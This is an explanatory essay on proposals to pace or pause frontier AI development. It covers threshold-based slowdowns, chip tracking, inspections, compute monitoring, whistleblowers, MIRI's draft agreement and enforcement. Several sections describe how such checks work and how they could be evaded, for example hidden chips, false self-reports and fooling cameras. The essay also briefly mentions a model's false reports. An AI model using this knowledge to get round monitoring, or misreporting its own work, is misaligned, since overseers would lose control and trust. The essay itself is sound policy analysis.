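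In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to coordinate on pacing. In September, however, Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump had shown no interest and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Singer thought Beijing might change its position if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

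### A slowdown that starts at a threshold

Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, propose a conditional version that is less like a pause. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff out of that research.

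Some of these resources would go to using existing AI more widely, such as by serving more customers or developing medical applications. The rest would go to making further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for them. For example, if Company A had 30,000 chips running experiments that its AI designed, it might move 10,000 to serving customers and 10,000 to safety tests. The riskiest research would continue on the remaining 10,000.

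A threshold might attract people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. Someone who expects progress to plateau early can accept a limit they think no company will reach. Fist and colleagues say progress could still be much faster than today's. They also warn that without a plan, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as the proposed ban on new AI data centres.

Fist and colleagues leave many important details open, including what the incentive would be and how high the thresholds should go. Company A could move its chips back in a day unless someone was watching. It could also count a tool for catching its model's false reports as safety work, even though the tool would let it automate more of its research. A threshold that relied on self-reporting would fail one of their own criteria, that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage careful companies, because an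 honest company would slow down before a dishonest one.

### Five ways to check

Leicht and Singer point out that companies would have to agree on what counts as pacing before anyone could check it. Checking a limit on the number of chips requires different evidence from checking a limit on the research AI systems do. Most of the detailed proposals for checking compliance come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who wanted to halt large training runs.

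Chip records could reveal whether a country has more computing power than it admits. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Suppose the records show two million chips, but inspectors can account for only 1.98 million. If the missing 20,000 were Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2025, they could exceed the draft's limit on a training run in about 14 hours.

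Records would expose how much computing power each company and country has, and where. Countries could start tracking new chips fairly soon, but finding those already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. China's growing chip industry also gives it a source of chips that foreign suppliers can't track.

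Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, examine how they are connected and confirm that idle ones are switched off. Cameras and seals could help monitor the site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspections need little new technology, so they could begin before most other checks. But they would expose the site's layout and security, and perhaps military work on the same machines. Inspectors also could not tell by looking at the chips whether they were being used to serve customers or to design a successor AI.

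Inspectors would have to monitor the computing work to tell the difference. Training a large model usually needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could look at network traffic or limit the speed of those connections. They could also require the operator to declare each job, and rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Monitoring can expose a company's most valuable secrets, including its training methods and its customers' data. Chips that report securely on their own use are not ready. Scher and colleagues think good versions would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be possible within months.

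Even good monitoring might miss automated research. Scher and colleagues explain that it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies, so an agreement to limit automated research would have to control how developers use existing models. Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid that task by stopping earlier.

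National intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the owner's permission. They can use satellites to detect construction and heat, examine electricity use, or intercept messages. These methods already exist and do not require countries to open their laboratories, though agencies may also take unrelated secrets. The methods work much better on large data centres than on a few researchers with ordinary computers. An agency may also be unwilling to show its evidence, because doing so could reveal how it obtained it. The IAEA has nevertheless used intelligence from member states to investigate nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea.

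Whistleblowers can report what satellites can't detect, such as a false declaration or a secret project inside a military base. They could also expose anything else they know, including methods unrelated to a violation. Countries could pass whistleblower protections quickly, but someone in an authoritarian state would need to be able to leave safely, so the draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

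Automation makes whistleblowers less reliable as a safeguard. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92%. With 10 people and thousands of AI agents, it is about 5%. Inspectors could partly make up for this by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside companies, but those auditors would need nearly as much access as employees.

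### Checking a pause without learning the secrets

A pause is credible only if rivals can check it, but a thorough check of Company A's research could show a rival country how the company trains its models. Some secrecy therefore protects the agreement as well as the company's profits. A country that learned Company A's more efficient training method could break the agreement with a quarter as many hidden chips, which would be harder to find.

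Privacy-preserving checks would let inspectors answer a narrow question while learning as little else as possible. Company A could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each job as it ran, which is a short code calculated from the program and its data. The code doesn't reveal the program or data, but any later change to either would produce a different code. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random, and Company A would load them into a sealed computer. The computer would check the fingerprints, rerun the jobs and report only whether the results matched and the jobs were permitted.

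If 1% of Company A's declarations were false, a random sample of 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was falsely declared. The method depends on a job giving the same result when it is run twice, which is not guaranteed with large models. Mowshowitz links to MIRI research that found others can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its operator reports enough information.

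Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors wouldn't learn the design of a warhead. They never put it into regular use. One difficulty was that both sides had to trust the equipment, and either might fear that the other had built in a way to steal secrets or fake a green light. A sealed AI computer would raise the same suspicion.

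The sealed computer would also need a rule for telling permitted work from prohibited research, and the same code can serve both. It could not detect jobs on undeclared chips. Slow cables avoid some of these problems because they limit what the chips can do, and nobody has to inspect the work. But they are imprecise and would do less to stop research that needs many separate small experiments.

These checks can show that a company has stopped, but they don't help critics decide whether its model is safe. A government could wrongly take the sealed computer's green light, which is evidence only of compliance, as proof that the model is safe.

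Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is at an early stage. Fist and colleagues want the US government and companies to form a consortium that would test the equipment and build one fully verifiable data centre. They also favour preparing verification measures with China through existing US-China talks on AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, look to past cooperation for lessons. Preparing the tools now doesn't commit either country to a pause, but without them any later promise to pause would rest largely on trust.

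### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI once kept its own research secret in case it helped others build more capable AI. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require governments to restrict such research everywhere. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks) until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

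The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The limits on training depend on the total number of calculations:

| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
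|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | About 7 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would have a stricter limit of 10²³ calculations.

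These limits would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years and 41 in five, too few for anyone to find reliably. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Some of this work could continue under supervision. Governments would ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

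Outsiders could still look for many flaws in existing models and publish what they found. Work that could also improve a model would be harder to classify. A method that reliably caught false reports might count as safety research or as a prohibited improvement in training, and officials of the technical body would decide which. Outsiders might find it hard to challenge the decision without describing the method.

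The draft also restricts research that would undermine verification. A critic who found a way to fool the cameras or the chips' security would have found a serious flaw in the agreement, but might break the law by publishing it. The draft's whistleblower protections cover people who report violations to the coalition or a member government, and don't mention journalists or the public. A better version would guarantee researchers the right to test the monitoring and to report weaknesses through coordinated disclosure.

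### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to study how to make powerful AI safe and how to defend against dangerous AI. He favoured several laboratories because a single one could make a disastrous mistake or fall under the control of one government. He expected the network to work alongside regulation of companies.

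The MIRI draft would stop everyone from building more powerful general-purpose systems, whereas Bengio's laboratories might have to build some to study or defend against them. The laboratories would have no shareholders, which removes one reason to hide a flaw, but their scientists could still become attached to their projects or feel pressure from the governments funding the work.

Scientists in one laboratory would have the skill to find flaws in another's work and, if the network shared its records, the access they needed. But Bengio accepted that the laboratories would have to keep some results confidential, since a dangerous group could use research on defences to plan an attack. Outside researchers would then depend on the network to tell them about its failures. The network could reduce that dependence by inviting outside critics into each laboratory and letting them publish their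 conclusions without the methods. It would also need to choose laboratories that use different approaches, so that their work is less likely to share the same flaws.

### Whether an agreement could be enforced

An agreement needs consequences for countries that break it. Under the MIRI draft, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could sabotage a project with a cyberattack or destroy its computers by force. This threat might restrain a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons.

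The inspection rules are also weak where they matter most, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Members could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to allow entry within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries run independent intelligence efforts.

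Scher and colleagues reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, so a government that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat. If they are right about the danger and leaders believe them, modest enforcement might be enough. But leaders who think they could control a superintelligence have a strong reason to cheat, and the draft agreement could do little to stop a superpower from cheating.

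China may also reject terms that freeze an American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to remain permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Pressure could bring China to negotiate, but it could also convince Beijing that pacing is meant to hold it back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes agreeing in advance on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That wouldn't require trust, but each country would still have to let the other see enough to know that the brakes were working.

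Even American companies might have trouble agreeing among themselves. Competitors that agree to limit their output can break antitrust law, and some people argue that the president could use that law to stop companies from coordinating on a slowdown. Leicht and Singer think the government would have to remove such barriers and write the industry's agreement into law, so that no company could ignore it.

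### Who would hold power, and what people would lose

A pause could protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Officials who monitored chips and researchers could also use that power against rivals or political opponents, particularly if the pause lasted decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but argue that without it, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and more transparency.

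That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it isn't, the surveillance would begin immediately to prevent a danger that might be far away. The draft also gives the most authority to two governments, each able to veto the technical body's decisions. Fist and colleagues' proposal creates less of this risk because it would start with preparation and apply limits only after a company crossed a threshold. A time limit on any emergency power, with a public vote to renew it, would help in either case.

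Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and colleagues warn that slowing AI could delay new treatments and economic growth. Investors would lose money too. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

The conditional proposal has a reasonable answer to this objection, because it would move chips to medicine and other uses instead of switching them off. Existing models could do much more good than they do now, and a serious accident might delay AI's benefits longer than careful pacing would. MIRI's draft would also keep existing models and specialised research, but MIRI admits that it would give up some benefits. A halt lasting decades would mean going without any treatment that only a more capable general-purpose model could have found.
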